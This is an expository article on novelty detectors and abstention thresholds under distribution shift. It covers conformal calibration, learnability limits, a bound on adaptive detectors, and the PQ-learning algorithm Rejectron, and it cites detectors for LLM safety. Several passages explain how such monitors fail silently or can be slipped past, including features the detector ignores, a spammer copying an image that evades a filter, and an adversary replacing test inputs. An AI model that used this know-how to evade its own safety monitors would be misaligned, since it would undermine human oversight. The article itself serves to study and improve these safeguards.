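# Whether novelty detectors and abstention thresholds keep their guarantees under distribution shift

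## What a novelty detector guarantees and what the guarantee assumes

A novelty detector is a rule that scores how unfamiliar each input to a learned system is. Researchers also call it an out-of-distribution detector, outlier detector or anomaly detector. It is needed because a learned system returns an answer for any input. For example, a network that sorts X-rays into healthy and diseased will also sort a photograph of a cat. An operator can set a threshold and have the system abstain on every input that scores above it, which means handing the input to a person or a safe fallback instead of answering. The detector, its threshold and the fallback together form a guard.

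Engineers build such guards for very different systems. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes one for robots. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes one for language models, which scores how far a model's internal activations lie from those it produces on safe material. Developers usually set the threshold with a calibration set, a batch of familiar inputs held back from training. A threshold set this way can carry an exact statistical guarantee, even if the detector is crude. The guarantee assumes that inputs in deployment resemble the calibration set, but the guard is meant for inputs that do not. Researchers disagree about whether abstention escapes that assumption or only moves it from the system to its detector.

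### From a score to a threshold

A hospital might use a learned classifier to read chest X-rays and run a novelty detector beside it. The detector might score a scan by its distance from the nearest training scan in one of the network's inner layers, or by how low the classifier's top probability is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) mentions both scores and states the common rule: declare the input novel if its score exceeds a threshold, and familiar otherwise. The scores have no natural unit, so a distance of 14.2 is meaningful only in comparison with the distances of ordinary scans.

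So the hospital sets aside 999 ordinary scans, on which it trained neither the classifier nor the detector, and computes a score for each. It also decides how often it can afford to send an ordinary scan to a radiologist for nothing. Call this tolerated false-alarm rate α, here 1%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the rule for turning n calibration scores into a threshold: put them in increasing order and take the k-th smallest, where

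k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

The proof assumes only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) points out that this holds for independent draws from a single distribution and for draws without replacement from a fixed pool. If the hospital shuffles 1,000 archived scans, calibrates on 999 and tests on the last one, the shuffling makes the scans exchangeable. But when it calibrates on March's scans and runs the guard in April, it has to assume that April's scans are exchangeable with March's.

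Now add the new scan's score to the n calibration scores, and suppose no two are equal. Under exchangeability the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks in the combined list. It exceeds the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is k + 1 or higher, and there are n + 1 − k such ranks. Therefore

P(false alarm) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) = 1 − k / (n + 1) ≤ α,

because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Ties can only lower the probability.

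For the hospital, 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score, or the tenth largest. A new ordinary scan sets off the guard if it ranks in the top ten of 1,000, which happens exactly 1% of the time. With fewer than 99 calibration scans, k would exceed n. No finite threshold could then guarantee the 1% rate, and the guard would have to let every scan through. The argument requires no assumptions about the network or the shape of the score distribution.

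Statisticians often put the same test in the form of a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one) / (n + 1).

The guard flags the scan when p ≤ α. A scan that scores above the threshold has at most nine calibration scores at or above its own, so its p-value is at most 10/1,000, or 0.01. A scan at or below the threshold has at least ten, so its p-value is at least 0.011, and the p-value rule therefore flags the same scans as the threshold. The p-value puts every detector's scores on one scale, but it is easy to misread. A p-value of 0.01 means that an ordinary scan would get a p-value this low at most 1% of the time, not that the scan has a 1% chance of being ordinary.

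### One calibration set

The 1% is an average over two random draws, the calibration set and the new scan, but a real hospital keeps a single calibration set. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the distribution of the true false-alarm rate across calibration sets. With continuous scores, it is Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. For the hospital that is Beta(10, 990), which has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so roughly nine hospitals in ten would have a true rate between 0.5% and 1.6%.

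Novello and colleagues showed this variation with photographs of house numbers. They divided about 530,000 images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, targeted a false-alarm rate of 10%, and measured the actual rate for each set on the remaining images. The rates differed from set to set. For calibration sets of that size, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

An operator who wants a guarantee that holds for more than the average calibration set can have one, but the detector becomes less sensitive. Bates and colleagues construct p-values that are valid for, say, 90% of all possible calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration points, an ordinary p-value of about 0.025 becomes about 0.038. They also show that sharing a calibration set makes the p-values of different inputs dependent, which can invalidate tests on whole batches. Fisher's method, for example, is a standard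 way of pooling p-values to test whether a batch contains anything novel. When every input is familiar, it should raise a false alarm 5% of the time at the usual setting, but it does so about 20.5% of the time when the new inputs outnumber a large calibration set three to one.

For a batch of a given size, more calibration data fixes all of these problems, but if the calibration set comes from the wrong distribution, adding more data from that distribution does not help.

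### False alarms, misses and errors that get through

The rank argument bounds the false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable inputs that the guard flags. The bound applies only to new inputs from the calibration distribution, but the operator wants the guard to pass every input the system can handle, including harmless inputs of kinds missing from the calibration set. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which sets a conformal threshold for detecting robot failures, states that the guarantee covers only successful runs under familiar conditions and that performance under shift must be tested experimentally.

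There is no guarantee on the detection rate, the share of inputs the guard should flag that it does flag, because the proof involves no novel inputs. Suppose the hospital replaced its detector with a random number generator. The random scores would be exchangeable, so the threshold would give false alarms exactly 1% of the time, and the guard would catch 1% of novel scans. Any detection rate above 1% has to come from the quality of the score, which depends on which novelties turn up. Chen and colleagues ran one of their detectors on six language models, each time at the threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe material. It caught between 26% and 68% of unsafe material, depending on the model. In their theoretical analysis, they note that controlling false positives does not by itself bound the rate of missed unsafe inputs.

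The hospital probably cares most about the selective error, the classifier's error rate on the scans the guard lets through. The threshold rule used no diagnoses, but estimating the selective error requires correct ones for the calibration scans. The estimate holds in deployment only if the scans that pass, together with their correct diagnoses, resemble those that passed in calibration.

The selective error, which is the error rate among scans the detector passes, depends on the detection rate. Suppose the classifier errs on 2% of ordinary scans and on half of the scans that show a disease absent from its training, and one scan in ten now shows this disease. Suppose also that the detector has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and that errors within each group are unrelated to the novelty score. If the detector flags 99% of the scans with the new disease, the selective error is just over 2%. If it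 flags only 1% of them, the selective error is 6.8%.

A classifier can also achieve a low selective error by abstaining on a whole group of inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a medical classifier that abstains on every image from a new scanner. It is very accurate on the images it accepts but of little use to anyone with the new scanner.

### Kinds of shift

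Zhao sorts distribution shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. Write X for the input and Y for the correct answer.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of X changes while the correct answer for each input stays the same. Angelopoulos and Bates give the hypothetical example of an MRI system that is calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults, then used on a population of 5% infants and 95% adults. If adults score higher than infants on the novelty detector, the false-alarm rate rises, and if the system makes more mistakes on adults, so does its error rate. Reweighting can correct for the shift when the operator knows how the mix has changed.

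Under label-prior shift, which Zhao calls label shift, the frequencies of the answers change, but each answer still produces the same kind of input. For example, pneumonia becomes more common in winter, but a lung with pneumonia looks the same as in summer. Suppose the hospital's detector flags 4% of pneumonia scans and 0.5% of the others. If one in seven calibration scans shows pneumonia, the overall false-alarm rate is 1%. If an epidemic then brings pneumonia to half of all scans, the rate rises to 2.25%, even though no scan is of a new type.

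Conditional shift, which Zhao calls concept shift, is a change in the correct answer for a given kind of input. For example, the hospital might adopt a new criterion for pneumonia. If the scans stay the same, so do their scores, and the false alarm rate remains at 1%, but the classifier's error rate can rise to any level. A detector that scores only the inputs cannot detect this shift at any threshold.

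Real shifts mix these kinds. Zhao describes the conformal guarantee as "distribution-free but not distribution-shift-free", meaning that it holds for any distribution as long as that distribution doesn't change.

### A loud failure and a silent one

Suppose the detector's scores on ordinary scans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the calibration set is large enough, the threshold will be very close to 2.326, the score that 1% of ordinary scans exceed.

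Suppose first that the hospital buys a new scanner. The images are slightly sharper, the classifier is as accurate as before, and every score goes up by 1. A scan now triggers the guard if its old score would have exceeded 1.326, which happens about 9.2% of the time. A department that takes 1,000 scans a day goes from 10 needless referrals a day to 92. The department will probably respond by raising the threshold. Chen and colleagues warn that loosening their own detector in this way also lets more of the dangerous inputs through.

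Now suppose the old scanner stays in use but a new disease appears, and its marks on the lung do not affect the features from which the detector computes its score. Scans of the disease then have the same standard normal distribution of scores as ordinary scans, so the guard passes 99% of them and flags 1%, as it does with ordinary scans. The daily count of referrals does not change, and nothing in the guard's log indicates a problem. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because the new scores are exchangeable with the calibration scores. However, the new inputs differ from the calibration inputs in a way that matters to the classifier but does not affect the score.

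### Why a good AUROC does not settle the matter

Papers on novelty detection usually report a single figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) equivalently describes the AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting one half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

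Adding the same number to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, but it changes the error rates at a fixed threshold. Suppose ordinary scans again have standard normal scores, and scans of another disease, which the detector does respond to, have scores with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The threshold stays at 2.326 while both groups' scores shift by the same amount.

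| Change to every score | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Up by 1 | 9% | 95% | 0.98 |
| Down by 1.5 | under 0.01% | 20% | 0.98 |

In the last row the detector ranks the scans as well as it ever did, and the guard misses four novel scans in five.

Even without shift, AUROC is a loose guide to performance at a particular threshold, because it averages over false-alarm rates that no operator would accept. The detector of Chen and colleagues had a higher AUROC on LLaMA3-8B (0.937) than on Ministral-8B (0.914), but at a 5% false-alarm rate it caught less of the unsafe material on LLaMA3-8B (46%) than on Ministral-8B (68%). The gap between AUROC and performance at a threshold can be wider under shift. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) found that a detector of AI-written text still separated human from machine writing well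 in a new domain, but caught only 48% of the machine-written texts at its default threshold.

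## The view that abstaining only moves the assumption to the detector

A hospital adds a novelty detector to its X-ray classifier because it doubts that future scans will all resemble the training scans. But its engineers chose the detector's features for how well they worked on past scans, and they set its threshold with a calibration set of past scans. If the hospital has reason to doubt the classifier on a new kind of scan, it has much the same reason to doubt the detector.

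The hospital could add a second detector to monitor the first, for example by checking whether the first detector's scores have begun to look unusual. "Unusual" again means unlike the past, so the second detector needs its own score, threshold and calibration set, as would a third detector monitoring the second. However many detectors the hospital adds, together they form a single rule, fitted to past data, for passing or flagging a scan. Any limit that applies to every detector therefore applies to the combined rule too.

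The calibration set contains no novel scans, so calibration alone gives no guarantee about the detection rate. Such a guarantee also requires an assumption about future novel scans. On this view, abstention only replaces an assumption about the classifier's inputs with one about the detector's inputs.

### A robot that stops when its input compresses badly

A version of this dispute appears in the forum discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, which began with a claim by the AI researcher Paul Christiano about worst-case failures. One commenter proposed shutting the machine down whenever its input leaves the training distribution. An autoencoder, a network that compresses each input to a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code, would detect when this happens. It learns to compress the kinds of input in its training data, so a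 large rebuilding error suggests an input of some other kind. In the commenter's example, an Atlas robot in a factory drops a part and opens an emergency exit while trying to retrieve it. The autoencoder, trained on factory scenes, rebuilds daylight, sky and distant buildings poorly, so the error passes the threshold and a simpler controller stops the robot.

A second commenter replied that this defines away part of the problem. The worry is that a robot's abilities carry over to new situations while its good behavior does not. If abilities can carry over, so can the autoencoder's ability to compress. Suppose the factory installs a new machine that has some AI. The robot might behave badly near it, having never trained alongside another AI, yet the machine may look and move enough like familiar ones for the autoencoder to compress it well.

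The second commenter also considered making the code so short that the training data cover every possible code. That would not be enough, because the autoencoder may give a new input the wrong code. For example, it might give a crouching person the code for a crate. The robot would have practiced a lot with that code, but only on crates.

The first commenter then suggested another detector, in which the robot would predict its next sensor readings, compare them with the actual readings, add up the errors over time and shut down if the total became unusually high. Unlike the autoencoder, this detector checks predictions against what happened, so it could catch a new machine that moves in surprising ways. But the commenter would define "unusually high" as some multiple of the error in simulation, so this threshold also comes from past data. The detector would also miss a machine that moves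 predictably but calls for different behavior.

Experiments support the point about compression. A model that assigns an input probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so more probable inputs compress better. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained three kinds of generative model on photographs of subjects such as dogs, trucks and horses. The models assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to photographs like those they had trained on. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) traced the effect to simplicity, finding that visually simple images got the highest likelihoods even when they were unrelated to the training data. Correcting the score for each image's complexity produced a detector about as good as the best of the time.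 Engineers could repair this failure only after someone had found a kind of novelty that exposed it.

### No score beats chance against every novelty

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved that no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance without assumptions about which novel distributions matter. A short argument shows the same for the AUROC.

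Take any detector that gives ordinary scans different scores. Let the "novel" scans be random draws from the lower-scoring half of the ordinary ones. Half of all ordinary scans then outscore every novel scan. Against the other half, a novel scan comes out ahead half the time. The AUROC is therefore

½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = 0.25,

which is worse than guessing. A detector that gives every ordinary scan the same score does better here, but it only reaches 0.5, because every comparison is a tie. No detector can therefore guarantee more than 0.5 against all possible novelties, and a detector that ignores its input already guarantees that much.

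This result is less damaging than it sounds, because nobody wants a detector to flag a batch of scans for being especially typical. A hospital can exclude such cases by assumption, and the theorem doesn't establish how strong that assumption has to be.

### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, investigated which assumptions are enough. In their setting a learner gets a sample S of n labeled familiar inputs and no novel ones. It has to produce a rule that classifies familiar inputs and marks novel inputs as novel. The risk R_D(h) of a rule h is its expected loss on a mixture D of familiar and novel inputs. The learner knows only that D belongs to some set of possible mixtures. Detection is learnable for that set if some algorithm A satisfies

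E[R_D(A(S)) − min R_D(h)] ≤ ε(n) for every D in the set,

where the minimum (strictly, an infimum) runs over all the rules available to the learner, and ε(n) falls to zero as n grows. In other words, enough familiar data must bring the learner close to the best available rule, whichever novelty turns up.

Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable when the set contains every mixture, because familiar and novel inputs can then overlap. Suppose two hospitals, North and South, have identical training scans, 10% of which are blurred, and half of the incoming scans at each hospital are novel. North's novel scans are all blurred in the same way as its familiar blurred ones, so the best rule there flags every blurred scan and misclassifies about 5% of all scans. South's novel scans look like nothing in the training data, so the best rule there passes the blurred scans and makes no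 errors. A learner that flags blurred scans has an error rate 5 percentage points higher than the best rule at South, and one that passes them has an error rate 45 points higher than the best rule at North. More training data cannot help, because both hospitals would supply the same data.

Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and novel inputs never overlap. For rules that are fully connected neural networks, they showed that detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital X-rays technically meet this condition, but a learner might have to see a large share of all possible images first. They also give conditions under which detection is learnable, including for images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in content and style, but conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work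 everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, think this picture is too pessimistic. The definition above is uniform, so a single sample size must suffice for every mixture in the set. They propose a non-uniform standard. The learner must still reach any chosen accuracy with any chosen confidence, but the amount of data it needs may depend on the distribution it faces. A hospital could not plan in advance how much data to collect, but the algorithm would stop once it had enough.

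Suppose, for example, that every novel input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The learner can draw a ball of radius τ around each training example, pass new inputs that land inside a ball and flag the rest. No novel input lands inside a ball, so the detector misses nothing, and false alarms become rarer as training data accumulate. How quickly they do so depends on how widely the familiar inputs are spread. Garov and Chaudhuri worked through several such assumptions:

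| Assumption | Learnable with enough data? | With a sample size fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and novel inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| Novel inputs lie more than a known τ away | Yes | If the familiar inputs' spread has a known bound |
| No overlap, and the density of one group varies smoothly, within known limits | Yes | If the familiar inputs' spread has a known bound |
| No overlap, and familiar inputs fill a convex region | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
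| The same, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

The first row strengthens the case for pessimism. When there is no overlap and nothing further is assumed, no learner can guarantee an error rate below π(1 − π), where π is the share of novel inputs. With 5% novel inputs, that is 4.75%, barely below the 5% detection error rate of a hospital that has no detector and passes every novel scan. Garov and Chaudhuri also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the right rule belongs to a class simple enough for ordinary supervised learning. In their counterexample, each rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. The class is very simple, but familiar examples do not reveal which number to exclude.

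These results only partly answer the regress argument. The hospital has to know τ, but it cannot work τ out from past scans, because τ depends on scans that nobody has seen yet. Scans of the new disease that got past the hospital's guard lie among the ordinary scans in the features the detector uses, so no positive τ fits them.

### What a classifier's features leave out

Whether novel inputs lie far from familiar ones depends on how the detector measures distance, and many detectors measure it using the features of a network trained for another task. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this is a mistake in principle. A network trained to separate cats from dogs learns features that distinguish the two, and an airplane may happen to have some of those features and get a confident label. These detectors look for inputs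 that lie far from the training features or lower the classifier's confidence, but an input from a new distribution can do neither.

Li and colleagues trained a small network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and a standard distance score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. For larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, they fitted a linear classifier to the features of both familiar and novel images. Real detectors can't train on the novel images they will face, yet even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups on difficult sets of novel images. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, but a more flexible classifier might reduce it using the same features.

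Another of their experiments bears more directly on the regress. They kept only the directions in feature space that best distinguished one set of novel images from familiar ones, which raised the distance score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one set made the detector worse on others. So although the features contained useful information, an engineer could select it only by knowing in advance which kind of novelty to expect.

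Adding a second detector did not reliably help. Li and colleagues summed a distance score and a confidence score. For some networks, the sum did better than either score alone on images of textures, but it had no clear advantage on two other datasets. Both scores depend on the network's features, so a novel image with the same features as a familiar one gets the same two scores.

Engineers can also train the detector on examples of novel inputs. *AP-OOD* (2026), which does this for text, notes that it is hard to find training examples that fully represent the novel inputs met in use, and that engineers usually substitute a large, varied collection of other material. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It flagged bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer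 to porcupines.

A better model of the familiar data also does not necessarily make a better detector. Zhang and colleagues attribute failures like the one with house numbers to poor estimates of the training distribution, which suggests that better estimates would help. Li and colleagues give a counterexample in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and novel inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A detector that uses the exact familiar distribution and flags inputs with low density under it has an AUROC of about 0.86. A detector that wrongly places the familiar mean far to the left in effect flags the largest inputs, and its AUROC is about 0.92. The wrong model does better because the novel inputs happen to be larger than the familiar ones. If the novel inputs had mean −2 instead, its AUROC would be about 0.08, while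 the correct model's would still be about 0.86.

Some reported failures instead come from errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that a different, widely used benchmark included one of the network's training classes among its "novel" inputs. Fixing this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper treats its finding as complementary to that of Li and colleagues, in whose study the dogs were in fact absent from training.

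### Two worlds with the same stream

The learnability results keep the familiar distribution fixed, and their detectors judge one input at a time. A hospital could try to do better by monitoring the whole stream of scores and adjusting the threshold as it changes. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) proves a limit on every such procedure that works without labels.

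Let P be the distribution of ordinary scores at calibration, assumed continuous, and let t₀ be the threshold that a share α of ordinary scores exceed. Let Q be the distribution of ordinary scores above t₀. Now compare two worlds:

- In the drift world there are no outliers, but the ordinary scores have changed from P to the mixture (1 − π)P + πQ.
- In the contamination world the ordinary scores still follow P, but a share π of the inputs are outliers, and their scores follow Q.

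The unlabeled stream has the same distribution, (1 − π)P + πQ, in both worlds. The old calibration data are the same too. Any procedure that uses only these data must therefore set its threshold the same way in both worlds.

Suppose it chooses a threshold t, and let q be the share of Q above t. In the contamination world, q is the detection rate. If t is at least t₀, the share of P above t is αq, because a share α of ordinary scores exceed t₀ and a share q of those exceed t. The false-alarm rate in the drift world is then

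(1 − π)αq + πq = q[π + α(1 − π)].

Keeping this at or below α requires

q ≤ α / (π + α(1 − π)).

A threshold below t₀ is no way out. All of Q lies above it, as does at least a share α of P, so the false-alarm rate in the drift world is at least (1 − π)α + π, which is greater than α. A procedure that holds false alarms to α in the drift world therefore cannot exceed the cap on detection in the contamination world. Choosing the threshold partly at random does not help, because the bound applies to each threshold it might choose. ∎

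When the share of outliers π is 0.05, the cap is 69% (0.10/0.145) at α = 0.10 and 17% (0.01/0.0595) at α = 0.01.

The hospital example shows why the figure is low. The hospital takes 1,000 scans a day and tolerates 10 false alarms. In the contamination world, 50 scans a day are outliers, and all of them score above the old threshold. So do 1% of the 950 ordinary scans, so the detector flags about 60 scans a day. In the drift world it also flags about 60 a day, all of them false alarms. If the hospital raises the threshold until the detector flags only 10 scans a day, it keeps about one flag in six. That restores the false-alarm rate in the drift world, but in the contamination world the detector then catches about 8 of the 50 outliers.

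Labels would remove the difficulty. If a radiologist checked enough of the flagged scans to learn which world the hospital was in, the hospital could keep the old threshold in the contamination world and catch every outlier, or raise it in the drift world. Additional detectors that monitor the first one's scores cannot distinguish the two worlds, because they all use the same unlabeled stream.

The theorem's two-world argument, which Balachandran credits to older work in statistics, describes a worst case in which the outliers' scores exactly match the upper tail of the ordinary ones. Balachandran points out that the outliers in the paper's own experiments are much easier to separate, and that the cap applies only to what a procedure can guarantee, so a procedure can do better on a given stream. Recording more than a single score for each scan might also make it possible to distinguish the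 two worlds, unless the outliers match ordinary scans in the added data too. Any procedure with a stronger guarantee has to assume some such difference between outliers and ordinary scans. Balachandran's own method for recalibrating the threshold makes this kind of assumption when it estimates the share of outliers from the stream.

### Whether the new assumption is weaker

Moving an assumption to the detector can still be progress if the new assumption is weaker than the old one. A classifier without a detector is safe only if it never receives a scan it cannot handle. The detector built from balls of radius τ requires only that any such scan lie more than τ from the ordinary ones. This holds automatically if no such scan arrives, so the new assumption is true whenever the old one is, and in many other cases.

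The same reasoning applies to an ordinary calibrated guard. If nothing has changed since calibration, the guard wrongly flags 1% of scans and does little other harm. In the earlier example, where one scan in ten shows a new disease, a guard that catches only half of the new cases still cuts the error rate from 6.8% to about 4.6%.

A defender of the regress argument can accept all of this and reply that the hospital doesn't know what share of the new cases its guard would catch. In experiments on popular datasets, Guérin and colleagues (2023) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that very good novelty-detection results can give a false impression of safety. They recommend judging a monitor by how well it discards wrong predictions instead. If radiologists keep reading a sample of the scans that pass the guard, a poor detector does little harm beyond raising false alarms.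 But if the hospital stops those readings because it trusts the guard, a disease that the detector misses can go unnoticed for longer than it would have without one.

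## The view that unlabelled deployment inputs remove the assumption

In the regress argument, every detector is a rule fitted to past data. But by the end of April the hospital also has April's scans. It can learn from them what the new scans look like, though not how often the classifier is wrong, because nobody has diagnosed them. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved that such unlabeled inputs, combined with abstention, are enough for a guarantee that holds however the new inputs are distributed.

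### What PQ learning promises

They call the setting PQ learning. P is the distribution of the training inputs and Q is the distribution of the deployment inputs, which can be anything. The learner gets n inputs from P with their correct answers and n inputs from Q without answers. One unknown rule f, from a known class C of yes-or-no rules, gives the correct answers under both distributions. The learner returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which to use it, and abstains outside S. Two quantities measure its performance:

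- rej_P, the probability that an input from P falls outside S
- err_Q, the probability that an input from Q falls inside S and h gets it wrong

A PQ learner guarantees rej_P + err_Q ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every P, every Q and every f in C.

The first quantity is a false-alarm rate. The second, err_Q, differs from the selective error because its denominator includes the new inputs on which the system abstains. If the guard passes 2% of the new scans and the classifier misreads half of those, err_Q is 1% but the selective error is 50%.

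PQ learning does not require the guard to flag novel scans, and a scan from an unfamiliar scanner can pass if the classifier labels it correctly. The results of Fang and colleagues therefore do not rule out PQ learning, because they apply when leaving a novel input unmarked counts as an error. Balachandran's two-world bound does not apply either, because it covers procedures that keep false alarms low even after the ordinary scores have drifted, and a PQ learner limits false alarms only on P.

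### Why it needs both abstention and the new inputs

Abstention is necessary because the training data may contain no information about the new inputs. For example, if every training scan is identical, any classifier can be wrong about every other scan.

The new inputs are necessary because the same mistake can recur many times. Suppose the classifier misreads one ordinary scan in a thousand, and a guard fixed in advance accepts at least one of the misread scans. If Q consists of near-copies of that scan, the error rate can approach 100%. A spammer could cause this deliberately by sending many copies of an image that gets past a content filter. It could also happen by accident if a new disease produced many similar scans that each look normal. The guard handles every copy the same way, so the repetition can be detected only from the batch of new inputs.

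Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate both points with intervals on a line. Suppose a scan is abnormal exactly when a particular measurement lies between two unknown limits. If the training data include abnormal scans, the interval must contain all of them and end before the nearest normal scan on each side. Each limit must therefore lie in the gap between an abnormal scan and a normal one, and the hospital can avoid all errors by abstaining in those two gaps.

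If every training scan is normal, the interval could lie in any gap between neighboring training measurements. Abstaining in every gap would reject almost every future scan, so the hospital can abstain only in gaps that contain more than k new scans and call everything else normal. The interval fits inside a single gap, so the hospital misreads at most k new scans. With 10,000 training scans, 10,000 new scans and k = 100, the error rate is at most 1%. Fewer than 100 gaps can hold more than 100 new scans each, and even the 100 widest would typically contain only about 6% of ordinary scans.

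### Rejectron

The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, Rejectron, extends this search for crowded gaps to other classes of rules:

1. Train h on the labeled data. Because f is in C, some rule in C fits the data perfectly, and h is such a rule. At first, S contains every input.
2. Among the rules in C that agree with h on every training input, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most new inputs in S.
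3. If c disagrees with h on at most a share ε of the new inputs, stop.
4. Otherwise remove from S every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

Ordinary training software can carry out step 2. The engineer builds an artificial dataset in which each training input is labelled with h's answer and counts n + 1 times, and each new input still in S is labelled with the opposite of h's answer and counts once. The rule that best fits this dataset is c. Disagreeing with h on a single training input adds more error than disagreeing with h on all the new inputs could remove, so c never disagrees with h on the training data.

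The true rule f agrees with h on all the training data, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. If h misclassified more than a fraction ε of the new inputs while they were still in S, f would disagree with h on all of them, and the algorithm could not stop. Errors are therefore rare, and the learner doesn't have to know which candidate is f. Rejections under P are rare because Rejectron never rejects a training input, and a fairly simple set that contains all n training inputs usually contains most other inputs from P.

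Suppose the hospital runs Rejectron on 1,000 new scans with ε = 5%, and 100 of them show a new disease that the classifier labels healthy. If C contains a rule that matches every training diagnosis and labels those 100 scans diseased, the algorithm cannot stop until it has rejected at least 50 of them. If only 30 scans show the disease, it may stop without rejecting any of them.

A variant called URejectron needs no labels. It searches for two rules that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many new ones. Engineers can therefore pair it with any separately trained classifier, though it may reject more inputs than necessary. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) uses Rejectron's idea to build a test for harmful shift.

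*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) shows how a guard can fail if it is simply a rule from C, trained to separate old inputs from new ones, that rejects whatever is clearly new. Suppose the rules are lines through the origin of a plane, with one answer on each side. The training inputs are two opposite points, u and −u, and the new inputs also include another opposite pair, v and −v. The answers for the first pair do not determine the answers for the second, so the guard should abstain on v and −v. But every line through the origin that misses the points puts u and −u on opposite sides, so none can separate one pair from the other. The paper's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first divides the inputs by h's answer. Each half then contains one point from each pair, and a line can separate those two points.

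### How much data the guarantee takes

The amount of data depends on the VC dimension d of the class C, which is the largest number of inputs that rules in C can label in every possible way. For intervals it is 2. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that Rejectron achieves err_Q ≤ 2ε\* and rej_P ≤ ε\* with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε\* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

Linear rules on nine measurements have d = 10. If δ is 5%, then with 100,000 labeled scans and 100,000 new ones, ε\* is about 10%, so the theorem allows an error rate of about 20%. With 10 million of each, ε\* falls to about 1.2%.

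Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks like √(d/n), whereas the usual bound for P = Q shrinks like d/n. Making it ten times smaller therefore takes about a hundred times as much data, rather than ten times as much. Each round of Rejectron removes more than a share ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The set S then depends on up to 1/ε rules, and this added complexity raises the bound on rej_P to about d/(εn). The square root arises because a smaller ε lowers the bound on errors but raises the bound on rejections, and the two balance when ε is about √(d/n).

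Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a better rate for every class, even with unlimited unlabeled inputs. For example, suppose a hospital's scans can show 100 rare patterns, each of which appears in one ordinary scan in 10,000, and one of the patterns signals a disease. About 37 of the patterns will be missing from a training set of 10,000 scans. Now suppose every new scan shows one of the 100 patterns, all equally often. If the dangerous pattern is among the missing 37, the hospital can abstain on all 37, which rejects 0.37% of ordinary scans, or call them all healthy, which misreads 1% of the new scans. Both rates are of the order of 1/√10,000, or 1%. More undiagnosed scans would not help, because the hospital would still have no diagnosis for the missing patterns.

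### An adversary who sees the classifier

In the transductive version of the problem, the learner has to make predictions for only one given batch. It first trains h. A test batch is then drawn from P, and an adversary who knows the training data, the true rule, h and the algorithm replaces as many of the inputs as it likes. The learner chooses S only after this. With high probability, for every possible altered batch, the inputs that S accepts and h misclassifies make up at most a share ε\* of that batch, and S excludes at most a share ε\* of the original batch. Here ε\* is again of order √(d/n), with smaller constants.

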